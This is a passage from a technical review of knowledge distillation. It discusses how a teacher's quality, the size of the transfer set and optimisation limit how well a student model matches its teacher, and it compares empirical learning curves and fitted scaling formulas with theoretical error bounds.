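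They also found that the KL divergence between teacher and student always increased as the teacher improved. Better teachers were therefore harder to copy, and beyond some point this outweighed the benefit of better targets. In the fitted formula, the result depends on how well each model can learn, and so on its training data as well as its size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the best student often comes from a relatively small teacher.

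In the four-term bound, a better teacher reduces $R_P(t)$ but can increase the measured mismatch by more, so the total can rise.

When trained on a moderate number of tokens, some students that were larger than their teachers reached a lower loss than the teacher. As the number of tokens grew towards 512 billion, their loss rose until it matched the teacher's, which the weak-to-strong bound of Yao and colleagues allows. The fitted formula can't represent students with a lower loss than their teacher, because it always adds a positive amount to $L_T$.

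### Spending new labels on the teacher

When teacher error dominates, correcting the teacher can help more than correcting individual labels. *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation* (2026) reports a test with models that predict the forces between atoms. The true labels come from density functional theory, a compute-intensive quantum-mechanical calculation. With the student's 70 training configurations held fixed, replacing the teacher's labels on 20 of them with true ones reduced the student's error. Using the same true labels to update the teacher, which then relabelled the other configurations, reduced it further. A student trained only on the 20 configurations with true labels did worse, so the teacher-labelled configurations helped too.

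*HuluOPD* (2026) measures how much of the teacher's advantage reaches the student. It distils five specialist medical models into small general ones, using questions without answers. Across 87 datasets, a student with 4 billion parameters gained about 0.7 points for each percentage point by which the teacher led it before training, and a student with 0.8 billion gained about 0.6. The students gained nothing where the teacher had no lead.

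The students' remaining mistakes also became more like the teacher's. After distillation, the teacher was also wrong on 64% of the larger student's errors, up from 38%. When both were wrong, the larger student chose the same wrong option as the teacher in 72% of cases, up from 55%. These experiments varied the teacher's error and did not establish the effect of sample size.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

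A student may also fail to match its teacher because training stops at a poor solution. The bound on excess risk includes this shortfall as $\eta$, which is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the smallest mismatch possible in $F$. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. The teacher's weights then give a mismatch of zero, so any mismatch left on the transfer set is due to optimisation.

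In a CIFAR-100 test with 20-layer residual networks, students agreed with the teacher on only about 79% of training images and, in similar runs, about 77% of test images. The optimisation shortfall was therefore about 21 percentage points, while the generalisation gap was only about 2. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate runs, but a tighter bound on the gap would have explained very little of the students' disagreement with the teacher.

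Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. The class $F$, the transfer set and the teacher were unchanged, so only the starting point can explain the difference. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not change agreement.

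"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" reports an experiment with LeNet-5, a small network. The teacher was trained on 200 MNIST digits, then distilled into an identical network using the full MNIST training set and up to 697,932 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. The extra examples brought the student close to its teacher because it could also fit them, which is harder in some other settings.

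Another experiment kept the number of examples the same and changed whether the teacher had seen them. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained teacher ensembles of 56-layer networks on one half. Students distilled on the other half matched the teacher more closely on test images, as we would expect from the theory for a fixed teacher. But students distilled on the teacher's own half were more accurate, probably because a teacher is more often right about images it has trained on and so gave them better labels. Using both halves gave the best results, although agreement was still only about 85%.

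### Learning curves for agreement and accuracy

The closest comparison with the standard bound comes from Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher on 60,000 images from an enlarged synthetic version of CIFAR-10, then distilled it into students using between about 1,200 and 1.2 million images (from 2% to 20 times the number used for the teacher). At most 5% of the images in the largest transfer set could have been in the teacher's training set. Training and test images came from the same collection, so $P$ and $Q$ were nearly the same.

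The generalisation gap for the loss that counts disagreements is how much more often a student agrees with the teacher on training images than on test images. A curve proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ fitted the measured gap well for every combination of teacher and student. Agreement on training and test images converged to the same value, which was below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher.

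Both results match what the theory suggests. Extra examples close the gap but don't remove the mismatch that remains on the transfer set after training. The fit is limited evidence, however. Lanzillotta and colleagues fixed the exponent at one half and fitted only the constant, so they didn't test whether another exponent would fit better. They also warn that their training settings for CIFAR-10 were not optimal, especially for the small networks. Fitting a constant to the curve also doesn't confirm the constant in the bound, which is far too large for ordinary networks.

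Accuracy on the true labels follows a different curve. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, with a teacher of the same design trained on all the data, the results were:

| Share of training data | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

When the transfer set grew from 2% to 10% of the data, the distilled student's error halved, close to the 2.2-fold drop that a $1/\sqrt n$ curve would give. From 40% to 100%, the error fell by only 8%, compared with 37% on such a curve. By 40%, the remaining error was mostly the kind that more data from the same teacher can't reduce. The fixed-teacher theorem does not strictly apply, since the teacher had trained on the same images.

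Distillation's advantage over direct training was largest on small samples, as in Zaheer and colleagues' low-data ImageNet test, and direct training caught up as samples grew. When the student was a residual network with 11.5 million parameters and the teacher had 150,000, direct training matched distillation at about 70% of the teacher's sample size. For a language model with 110 million parameters and a teacher with 27 million, it did so at 8% of the teacher's sample size.

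Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that the crossover point is inversely proportional to the ratio of student size to teacher size. But the image student, which was 77 times the size of its teacher, had a later crossover than the language student, which was 4 times the size of its teacher. To fit both results, the constant of proportionality would have to be over 100 times larger for the image task than for the language task.

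They also found that agreement with the teacher on test images rose with the gain from distillation, and propose revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion that the two are often unrelated. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two accurate models agree on every input that both get right. Stanton and colleagues had warned about this and compared students of different teachers to account for it.

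### Fitted curves and upper bounds

A measured curve contradicts an upper bound only if the error is higher than the bound allows, so a different slope isn't enough. In the earlier linear example, the bound on the gap was 0.115 at 10,000 inputs and fell as $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose a student's measured gap is 0.02 at that point and falls only as $n^{-0.2}$. The gap stays below the bound until about 3.4 million inputs, so an experiment with a million would find a different exponent without contradicting the bound. If the gap instead fell faster than $1/\sqrt n$ from that point, it would always stay below the bound.

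The theory doesn't predict a single exponent for how the student's error falls with the number of teacher-labelled prompts, $n$. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies a single student trained to copy an ensemble that reasons step by step. The student class contains the true function, which differs from the ensemble only where the ensemble is wrong. Because such errors are rare, the bound on the student's error falls as $1/n$. If the student class can't come this close to the teacher, the general rate is $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100 prompts at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. A measured exponent between one half and 1 is compatible with both bounds.

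A good fit does not guarantee accurate predictions for a new student. Busbridge and colleagues calculated narrow confidence intervals for their coefficients, but those intervals assume that the formula is right and that new runs resemble the old ones. They also tested the formula on stronger models than those used to fit it, and its predictions were within about 1%. That is impressive for planning, but 1% of a loss of 2.16 is about 0.02, which is larger than the 0.01 advantage predicted for the stronger teacher over direct training at 512 billion tokens. An engineer therefore cannot reliably use the formula to predict which method would give the lower loss at that size.
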